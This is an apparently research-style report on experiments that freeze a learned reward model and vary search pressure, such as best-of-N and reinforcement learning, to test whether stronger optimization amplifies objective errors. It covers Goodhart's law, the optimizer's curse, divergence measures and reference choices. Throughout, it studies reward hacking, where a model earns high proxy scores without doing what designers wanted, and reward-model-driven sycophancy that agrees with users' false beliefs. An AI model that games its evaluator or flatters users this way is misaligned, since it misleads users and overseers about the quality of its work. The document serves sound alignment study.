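# Experiments that vary optimization pressure on a fixed learned objective

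## What is held fixed, what is varied, and why

Experiments that vary optimization pressure on a fixed learned objective test whether searching harder makes a small error in an AI system's objective do more damage. A learned objective is whatever a trained system scores or pursues, which rarely matches exactly what its designers intended. Engineers often get more out of such a system by sampling more answers, planning further ahead, or running more optimization steps, all of which search harder for outputs that score well. A common worry in AI alignment is that the extra search finds outputs where the objective is wrong. To test this, a researcher holds the objective fixed, gradually increases the amount of search, and checks the results against a more reliable standard.

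In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had each of three small language models, of one to two billion parameters, generate 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer, scored every answer. From these scores, the researchers could calculate the average result of best-of-N selection for any N up to 256. Best-of-N selection means drawing N of the answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Two larger reward models, of about eight billion parameters each, graded the selected answers. No network's weights changed as N went from 1 to 256.

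The small reward model is the evaluator in this experiment, the trained component that scores outputs. It is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same while the search varies. Its score for the chosen answer is the proxy score. The two larger models together form the trusted reference, a more reliable measure of what the designers wanted. Wang and colleagues used the reference only to judge outputs, not to choose them. The average of the two models' scores for the chosen answer is the reference score. All scores are in standard deviations over one shared set of outputs, so the reference score can be subtracted from the proxy score. The difference is the gap.

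N sets the optimization pressure, or how strongly the procedure selects for outputs that the evaluator scores highly. At N = 1 there is no selection. As N grows, the winner's average proxy score cannot fall, because adding candidates never lowers the maximum. A rising proxy score is therefore expected, and the informative result is how the reference score changes as N grows.

### The five parts of the design

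Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for this kind of study in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, used the smaller models to select answers, and graded the selected answers with the gold model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used problems with checkable answers, so their reference is whether the chosen answer is right, but their experiment has the same five parts.

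| Part | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Gui and colleagues (mathematics test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | Reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters | Reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Four reward models |
| Source of candidates | Three small language models | A GPT-3 model, usually of 1.2 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Search procedure | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |
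| Adjustable pressure | N up to 256 | N up to 1,000, and 60,000 in one run | N up to 256 |
| Trusted reference | Two larger reward models, averaged | The gold reward model | Whether the answer is correct |

Wang et al. and Gao et al. also ran reinforcement learning against their reward models, which changes the source of candidates during training.

This report lists the source of candidates separately from the evaluator because Gui and colleagues found that the risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, depended on the pairing of language model and reward model. An evaluator may badly overrate some odd kind of answer, but this does no harm under best-of-N if the language model never produces that kind. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) omits this dependence on the language model. It treats reward hacking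 as a property of the evaluator, with search pressure as a separate setting.

The reference must never be used to choose the winner. Scott Garrabrant explained the statistical reason in his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The winner is chosen with one imperfect measure, and its true value is then estimated with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they set aside test data. If the second measure also influenced the choice, selection would favour its errors too, and its estimate would be too high.

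In practice the independence is only partial. Wang and colleagues' gold models also labelled the training data for the small reward models. As a check, the researchers used two judges from an unrelated family of language models, which agreed with the gold scores on 85% and 86% of pairs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot detect any mismatch between their gold model and what people want, because the gold model defines what counts as good. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent measure really measures. Checkable answers come closest to the ideal, but only some tasks have them.

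### Where the question came from

Before these experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considered trained networks that run their own search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. Programmers write the training objective, but they do not write the objective that such a network ends up using internally. The two objectives may agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere, which the paper calls pseudo-alignment. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that sought doors and one that sought red things would earn the same reward in these mazes, but they would go to different places in a maze with blue doors and some other red objects.

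In that example the fault shows only when the surroundings change, but in another of their examples more search is enough. Suppose that an agent can achieve its objective by a simple strategy, which also serves the training objective, or by a complicated one, which does not. While the agent has found only the simple strategy, it behaves well. If it runs for longer, it may find the complicated one, even though its objective is the same. Hubinger and colleagues call the early good behaviour suboptimality alignment, because it depends on a shortcoming in the search. They offered this as a possibility and ran no experiment, but their example nearly describes one in which the objective is held fixed and the search is given more time.

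Garrabrant, who co-wrote that paper, had made the statistical part of the argument in a short post, *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). One of its examples shows how selecting the largest of many samples makes a rare value common. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. The largest of 10,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 27% of the time, and the largest of a million almost always does.

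Another example shows how a small error in the target can barely matter under weak search but determine the outcome under strong search. Suppose random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the search keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the one kept comes from the low end 49% of the time and the high end 51% of the time. Raising the target by 0.002, to 0.501, swaps those percentages, which hardly anyone would notice. With 10,000 numbers, the same change moves the number kept from almost certainly near 1 to almost certainly near 0.

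Garrabrant's claim covers "any optimization at all", with no need for an adversary. But the examples establish only that amplification can happen, and some errors are immune to it. In the simplest case, given by Wahi, an evaluator overrates every output by the same amount but still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm at any N. Measurement is needed to determine whether the errors of real evaluators are more like that constant or more like the misplaced 0.499.

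### Goodhart's law

The same concern has long been known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The basketball examples below are from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where Garrabrant first proposed the four kinds.

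- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who may be much shorter.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.
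- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and starts to practise.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the measure. Hopeful players lie about their height.

They have different consequences for an experiment on search. Take the regressional kind in its simplest form, where an output's true quality X and the evaluator's error Z are independent and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an output with proxy score s is then

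E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is always positive. If quality and error vary equally, it is one half, and each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real quality. The gap widens as the search gets stronger, but the outputs keep improving. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this does not feel like what the original law was about. The objection is fair here, because people who worry about amplification usually expect results to get worse.

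A reversal is a stretch over which the reference score falls while the proxy score rises. Well-behaved noise of this sort cannot produce one. Gao and colleagues observed reversals and attributed them mainly to extremal Goodhart, a distribution shift in which selection moves the answers away from those the reward model was trained on. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise alone can also cause reversals if very large errors are common enough. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the outputs with the very highest proxy scores tend to get worse as their scores rise.

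Causal Goodhart should matter little in best-of-N. Garrabrant points out that it disappears when one only samples outcomes and picks among them, without intervening to raise the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to show adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their results might not carry over to models that could show it.

### Why the objective has to stay frozen

These experiments freeze the learned objective because training changes a system's objective and its competence together. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a system would tend to become competent at pursuing some proxy first, and would only later, if at all, become better aligned. If a study compared one system early and late in training and the later version did worse by the designers' standard, its objective might have drifted, or it might be pursuing the old, slightly wrong objective with more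 skill. The results would look the same in both cases, and freezing the objective rules out the first.

An experiment can freeze the evaluator and still let the language model that produces the candidates learn. Wahi distinguishes best-of-N, which keeps both fixed and only tightens selection, from reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, in which the language model adapts to the evaluator. For one pairing of language model and reward model, Wang and colleagues found that formatting such as lists accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, although at step 100 it was still narrowing the gap. Formatting contributed nothing to the gap under best-of-N, which could only choose among answers the original model already produced. The reward model was frozen in both cases, so a study that uses reinforcement learning measures the effects of what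 the language model learns along with those of stronger selection.

The effect of optimization pressure is even harder to isolate when developers also revise the evaluator during training. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model at intervals would raise the final reference score for the same total movement of the language model. A study that allowed such retraining might therefore find extra pressure harmless only because the evaluator had improved. Revising the evaluator can also make pressure look more harmful. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that systems and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. Freezing the evaluator removes both sources of bias but makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, since developers who notice a bad evaluator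 usually change it.

### Evaluators outside the system and objectives inside it

The objective in the experiments so far has been a separate network, so a researcher can read its score for any output and can swap it for another network while everything else stays the same. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score the same pool of mathematics answers, so any difference in outcome must come from the reward model.

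This is not possible with the agents that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because their objective, if they have one, is somewhere in the weights and an investigator has to infer it. Behaviour may not be enough to identify it. In another of their examples, a lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, and always ten seconds later. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values light will both press the button as often as they can.

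Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is still no established method for attributing goals to language model agents. One difficulty is that an agent that keeps missing a goal may lack either the skill or the goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate small grid mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and when it strayed from the best route, 75% of the stray moves went towards the key. The agent may have a slight preference for keys, or keys may just distract it. If it collected more keys when given longer to reason, that would not show which explanation is right.

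Inverse reinforcement learning partly gets around this problem by working backwards from behaviour to the objective that would best explain it. *IR³* (2026) applies it to trained language models and produces a separate reward network that people can inspect. But Arghal and colleagues note that behaviour is enough to identify a goal only under strong assumptions, which language-model agents are unlikely to meet. A reconstructed objective therefore has its own errors, and experimenters who used one in a search experiment would have to distinguish those errors from the agent's.

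Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a halfway arrangement as a possible safeguard, in which programmers train a network to predict the reward but write the search themselves. The objective is still learned, and may still be wrong away from the training data, but researchers can read its scores and change the amount of search. Best-of-N with a reward model works like this, and so do programs that plan with a learned value network. Most of the evidence comes from such systems. Much less is known about objectives inside an agent, where the worry about pseudo-alignment began.

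## What pattern would count as amplification

An experiment that varies optimization pressure produces two curves, the proxy score and the reference score at each setting of the search. An amplification signature is a pattern in these curves which shows that search is magnifying an error in the objective, not just revealing noise. Under regressional Goodhart, the gap between the curves widens even though the evaluator's only fault is noise, so a widening gap alone doesn't establish amplification.

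### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described this effect of noise years before anyone ran best-of-N on a language model. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option turns out to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average out to zero), because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive.

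*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the option with the highest estimate is chosen, its true value falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

The general proof starts with the truly best option, for which the estimate minus the true value averages zero. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its difference must average zero or more.

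The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, it drops to 0.54, and the best option is selected 73% of the time. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), which replaces the 0.22 that the original paper reported because of a simulation error. The shortfall is also smaller when the estimates share errors, since an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect which option is selected.

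### What noise alone predicts

Best-of-N is a choice of this kind, with the evaluator's scores as the estimates. With the means of true value X and independent error Z both set to zero, the normal-noise formula from Gao and colleagues gives the expected gain in reference score over N = 1:

reference gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Let X have a standard deviation of 1 and Z a standard deviation of 0.5. Their variances are 1 and 0.25, so X accounts for a fraction 0.8 of the proxy score's variance, and the proxy score has a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of ten proxy scores averages 1.54 × 1.12 = 1.72. On average, 0.8 × 1.72 = 1.38 of that is real quality.

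| N | Proxy score | Reference score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

The gap doubles between N = 10 and N = 1,000, even though the evaluator has no systematic error. The reference score also doubles, so drawing the extra samples would produce much better answers.

Evidence of amplification is convincing only if this kind of noise could not produce it. Researchers can look for five results, in rough order of strength: a growing gap, a gap larger than noise predicts, a reversal, a reference score below its level at N = 1, and the same named error in independent runs.

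### A growing gap

A growing gap shows that the proxy score is becoming a worse forecast of quality, but not that the search is making bad choices. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each noisy estimate with what was expected beforehand. In the example above, that means multiplying every proxy score by 0.8. This removes the gap at every N, but best-of-N returns the same answers because the order of the scores doesn't change.

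*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies how companies pick the winner of a randomized experiment. It distinguishes the overestimate of the winner's value from regret, which is the loss from not choosing the truly best option. In the example with three equally good options, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high, but regret is zero because any choice is equally good. The gap in a search experiment corresponds to the overestimate, so it can grow while regret stays small.

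A flat gap is more informative. It means that, up to the largest N tested, stronger search has not found answers that the evaluator overrates more than usual on average.

### A gap larger than noise predicts

To calculate how much of the gap noise explains, a researcher needs to estimate Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), the fraction that was 0.8 in the example. Under the assumptions above, it equals the slope of the best-fitting line when reference score is plotted against proxy score for answers taken at random. If the slope is 0.8 and the proxy score at N = 1,000 is 3.62, the expected reference score from noise alone is 2.90. If the measured score is only 2.40, noise does not explain the remaining half point.

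Gao and colleagues interpret their curves similarly. They attribute the difference between the two curves' slopes under light pressure to noise, and most of the later downward bend to distribution shift.

An excess gap means that the simple noise model is wrong somewhere, but amplification may not be the cause. The formula assumes normal distributions, but real quality may have a ceiling. For example, if the reference score measures whether mathematics answers are correct, it cannot exceed 100%, while the proxy score may keep rising.

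The size of the gap between the proxy and reference scores also depends on their units. If a researcher rescales both scores to have a standard deviation of 1 among unselected answers, the gap at N = 1,000 in the example shrinks from 0.72 to 0.34. Stretching the top of the proxy scale would enlarge the gap without changing which answers are selected. A fall in the reference score is better evidence, because no rescaling of the proxy can create it.

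### A reversal

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking by such a fall. The definition covers search methods with an adjustable setting, such as N, where a higher setting raises both the proxy score and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. Hacking occurs if the expected true reward at every setting above some threshold is lower than at the threshold, even though the proxy score and the divergence keep rising. This definition is stricter than a reversal, which allows the true reward to recover later.

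One experiment used 60,000 generated answers to a single prompt and a proxy with a deliberate fault. The proxy equaled the true reward for most answers, but among those with the highest proxy scores, the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, best-of-N did worse from about N = 50 than a softer rule that sometimes passes over the top scorer. The softer rule earned 10% more true reward. A fault this small matters because the highest-scoring of 10 answers comes from the top 5% about 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 about 92% of the time.

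Independent noise can cause a reversal if it is heavy-tailed, but also if it consists of rare errors of a fixed size. Suppose that half of a model's answers are good and worth 1, half are bad and worth 0, and the evaluator adds 10 points to a random 1% of answers regardless of quality. At N = 10, the highest-scoring answer is good 95% of the time. At N = 100, at least one answer has probably received the extra points, and it may well be bad, so the figure drops to 76%. At N = 1,000, about ten answers have received them, almost always including a good one, and the figure rises to 99%. An experiment that stopped at N = 100 would find a reversal that disappears with more search.

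This example also contradicts a theorem in the same paper. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that under best-of-N, any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, so it can improve steadily, rise and then fall (hacking), fall and then recover, or decline steadily. The curve in the example changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

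A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) helps narrow down the cause of a reversal. It shows that overoptimization does not occur when errors are independent of quality and do not have heavy tails. The reward models examined in the paper had light tails, so the paper attributes the reversals that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and quality. Answers with large errors may have features that also make them worse. But the theorem concerns the limit of very strong selection, so a temporary dip like the one at N = 100 could still occur without dependence.

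### A reference score below the unsearched baseline

Independent noise, heavy-tailed or not, cannot push the expected reference score of best-of-N below its value at N = 1. With the same noise, a better answer gets a higher proxy score and is therefore more likely to be selected. Because the noise doesn't depend on answer quality, selection either raises the expected reference score or leaves it unchanged.

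The proof takes a few lines with an exact formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let U be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). At N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, while a median answer almost never wins. For any quantity g, the change in its average compared with N = 1 is

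N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where the covariance is over the original model's answers. Now let g be the true value X. For any fixed error Z, a higher X can only raise U, so the covariance at that Z is zero or positive. Because Z is independent of X, the average of X is the same at every Z, and differences between noise levels add nothing to the total. The change is therefore never negative.

If the reference score falls reliably below its level at N = 1, the evaluator's errors must depend on quality. This result is also the easiest to interpret in practice, because the search has done worse than no search.

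Selection can lower the reference score even if the evaluator doesn't overrate bad answers on average. Suppose half the answers are worth 1 and the evaluator scores them exactly. The other half are worth 0, and the evaluator scores them +2 or −2 with equal probability. The errors average zero for both groups, but only bad answers get the top score of +2. When the highest-scoring of N answers is chosen, the expected reference score falls from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.31 at N = 4 and 0.06 at N = 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* has a similar example with normal distributions, in which the evaluator is noisy only about answers of middling quality and extreme selection eliminates the whole gain.

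The evaluator may be flawed even if the score stays above the baseline. A reward model with a serious systematic error may still track quality well enough for best-of-N to beat a random answer.

### The same named error in independent runs

To identify what is wrong with an evaluator, researchers have to name a specific error, predict when search will make it more common, and check the prediction on fresh samples, because score curves don't show what the error is. Shapira and colleagues did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

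Best-of-N increases sycophancy exactly when answers that endorse the user's false belief have a higher average U^(N−1) than the others, where U is the fraction of the model's answers that the reward model scores lower. This means that the agreeing answers are over-represented among the top scorers. A parallel condition holds for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Under light optimization pressure, it simplifies to a comparison of average scores, and sycophancy rises if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than answers that correct the user.

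Average scores can mislead under heavier pressure. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, every agreeing answer scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for a rare few that score much higher. Light pressure increases sycophancy, but heavy pressure reduces it by favoring the rare high-scoring corrections. The same happens with best-of-N. If the model agrees half the time and 1% of its corrections are high scorers, the selected answer is sycophantic 95% of the time at N = 10, 61% at N = 100 and less than 1% at N = 1,000.

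The test used factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored these with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then divided the prompts by which group had scored higher and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on those where accurate answers had.

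Random noise is a poor explanation for this result, because the two groups of prompts moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted from separate answers. Agreement was also favoured about equally often with all three reward models, which suggests that the cause lies in the human preference data rather than in one network. Shapira and colleagues show that the data could have this effect, because a reward model that fits human preferences exactly favours agreement whenever the people comparing answers favour it on average, with strong preferences counting for more than weak ones.

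The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. Instructions to agree may also change an answer's tone, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging style. A rise in one specific error also doesn't show whether the answers got worse overall. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so stronger search might reduce total sycophancy while increasing it on the remaining prompts.

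### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in an evaluator never affect the outcome, so finding an error is not enough to show amplification. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of error that usually do no harm in policy gradient training. This form of reinforcement learning generally shifts a model's probability towards outputs that score above its current average. One kind is a wrong score below the model's initial average, since the output would lose probability anyway. The other is a wrong score for an output the model hardly ever produces.

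Some evaluator errors even help training. In one of the researchers' simulations, the best output is worth 1, a mediocre output is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth −1, and the model starts out much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. Training on these true values concentrates the model on the mediocre output, where progress stalls. If the evaluator wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the model moves straight to the best one. The researchers prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proofs cover a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients.

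Best-of-N is different because it involves no learning that could stall. Ranking by true value already selects the best candidate, so an evaluator's errors cannot improve the result. Errors about rare answers can still be harmless, but only while N is small enough that those answers are unlikely to appear. An answer that a model produces once in a million tries has a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 candidates and a 63% chance of appearing among a million. An error about that answer is harmless at the smaller N but may decide the outcome at the larger one. Similarly, the longer policy gradient training runs, the rarer an output must be for errors about it to be guaranteed harmless.

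It is hard to tell in advance which errors will matter. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and compared ways of predicting which reward model would bring the most improvement. A measure of accuracy that ignored probably harmless errors usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Researchers who suspect a particular error therefore need to show that it becomes more common as N grows, and that the answers containing it have lower reference scores than the answers they displace.

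## Measuring pressure and divergence

Plotting these experiments requires a unit of pressure for the horizontal axis and a common scale for the proxy and reference scores on the vertical axis. The choice of unit can determine whether two search methods look alike or very different. A poor choice of reference can make a reversal appear or disappear.

### Budgets and bits

The simplest measure of optimization pressure is the raw budget: samples in best-of-N, simulated moves in a planner, training steps, or tokens (word fragments) written by a reasoning model. Budgets are easy to record and determine how much compute a run uses, but equal increases in budget don't produce equal increases in pressure. In best-of-N, doubling N from 500 to 1,000 raises the best score only slightly. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of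 the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled the divergence.

Bits of selection count how many times the search has halved the set of candidates. Choosing one answer from N applies log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for N = 1,000. For other kinds of search, if only a millionth of the original model's plans score at least as high as the chosen plan, the search has applied about 20 bits. But estimating such a small fraction takes millions of samples from the original model, often more samples than the search itself used.

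### The KL formula for best-of-N

KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability under the original model, averaged over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Under best-of-N, researchers can calculate the KL divergence without knowing any of the model's probabilities. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is again the fraction of the original model's answers that score no higher. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers:

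KL = log N + (N − 1) × E[log U]

If no answers tie, the candidates' values of U are N random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the winner has the largest. The logarithm of the largest averages −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The last column of this table assumes that proxy scores follow a normal distribution.

| N | Bits (log₂ N) | KL divergence (nats) | Average winning score (standard deviations above the mean) |
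|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 4.27 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did in their longest run, takes 60 times as much compute and adds about 4 nats of divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the evaluator prefers one of them. Selection can at most double the preferred output's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at N = 1,000.

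The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the candidates. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 1,000 and a δ of one in a billion, this bound is 0.002 nats. Long free-form answers will often meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers won't. Tied scores also make the formula inaccurate, even if every answer is worded differently. If an evaluator only passes or fails answers, and passes half of them, selection cannot move the model by more than 0.69 nats.

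### Why KL divergence cannot rank search methods

KL divergence works well as a unit of pressure within a single search method, but it can be misleading when used to compare methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against doing so. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. One reason is that a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score.

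*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes an automated search for token strings that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly. The language model Llama 2-chat would produce the best string found with a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that returned this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat would diverge from it by 13.35 nats, more than best-of-60,000 sampling does, but its average proxy score would be less than 0.03 higher.

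A model can also become much more dangerous with little KL divergence from its original distribution. Suppose it gives a disastrous answer once in a million tries, and a search method raises that to once in a hundred. The answer is now 10,000 times as common, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-two sampling.

A very small KL divergence limits the damage if the true reward has a fixed range. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use a standard inequality to show that the average true reward can rise by at most √(KL/2) times its range. The same inequality limits how far it can fall. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 10% of the range. By 2 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 20, the limit is the whole range and is no longer informative. The proxy score has no such limit if it is unbounded and heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic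 Goodhart* proves that a model could then reach any average proxy score at almost no KL divergence, by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores.

KL divergence has a further weakness for agents that act over many steps. Researchers usually calculate it from the probabilities of individual actions, but a small change in actions can take an agent into very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends comparing how often the agent ends up in each situation. It also replaces KL with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm, and subtracts one. Chi-squared divergence is therefore much more sensitive to rare outputs that have become common. In the example of the disastrous answer, it is about 100, roughly the same as for best-of-200.

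Chi-squared divergence also helps to show how much harm a given amount of search could do. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the original model, and they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A simple bound of this kind, with both gains in standard deviations of the original model's scores, is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²).

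For best-of-N without ties, χ² equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). If the correlation is 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound guarantees a true gain of about 0.5 at N = 10. At N = 100 it allows a loss of 0.8, so a strong correlation on ordinary outputs does not guarantee that heavy selection is safe.

The last option is to use the proxy score itself as the unit of pressure. Every search method in these experiments tries to raise it, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked more alike on this axis than on a KL axis. It also shows when a search isn't working, because the proxy score then doesn't rise with a larger budget. But each evaluator has its own scale, so the proxy score can't show whether two evaluators faced equal pressure. It also becomes uninformative near its maximum, for instance when a verifier gives almost every selected answer a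 99.9% chance of being correct.

### Pressure in small decision problems

In problems small enough to solve exactly, researchers can vary pressure from random behaviour to perfect optimization. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using problems such as finding a route across a grid of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made proxy rewards by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. The proxies were not learned, but each stayed fixed while the pressure changed.

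The agent maximized the proxy reward plus α times a bonus for acting randomly. The researchers defined optimization pressure as e^(−α), which is close to 0 when the bonus dominates and close to 1 when the proxy reward dominates. They also tried a version in which the agent picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value divided by α. Under the first definition, doubling all the proxy rewards has the same effect as halving α, so a pressure of 0.9 is comparable across two problems only if their rewards are on similar scales.

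Karwowski and colleagues measured the damage by normalised drop height. They scaled true reward so that the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop height is the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. If true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop height is 0.2. It was above zero in 19.3% of their experiments, so in most experiments true reward was still at its highest under full optimization.

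Karwowski and colleagues computed rewards almost exactly, but language model experiments estimate reference scores from a sample of prompts, which makes the scores noisy. Because of the optimizer's curse, this noise alone can produce a positive drop height when the true curve is flat. Researchers can avoid this bias by locating the peak with half of the prompts and measuring the drop with the other half.

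The paper also explains geometrically why the drops occur. It represents each way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the agent takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction in this space. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both rewards. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it must turn to follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Stronger optimization takes the path across more faces, and each turn adds another risk that the true reward will fall.

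This picture suggests a rule for stopping early. Suppose a designer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. As optimization continues, each unit of movement through the solid brings less proxy reward. The rule halts the search once this rate is so low that some true reward within the angle could be falling. It prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss is large because the rule stops when any true reward within the angle could be falling, even though most of them would have kept rising.

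### Choosing a trusted reference

The vertical axis depends on the reference, and experiments have used four main kinds.

| Reference | Cost | Main source of error | Risk of sharing the evaluator's blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | High | People disagree, and some answers only look good | High if the evaluator learned from similar people's preferences |
| Larger "gold" reward model | Low | Its own learned mistakes | High if it has similar training data or started from the same network |
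| Exact checker | Very low | Anything the check leaves out, such as bad reasoning behind a correct answer | Low, unless the evaluator learned from the same incomplete check |
| Simulator | Moderate | Differences from the real world, and mistakes in the formula for the true reward | Low, unless the evaluator learned in the same simulator |

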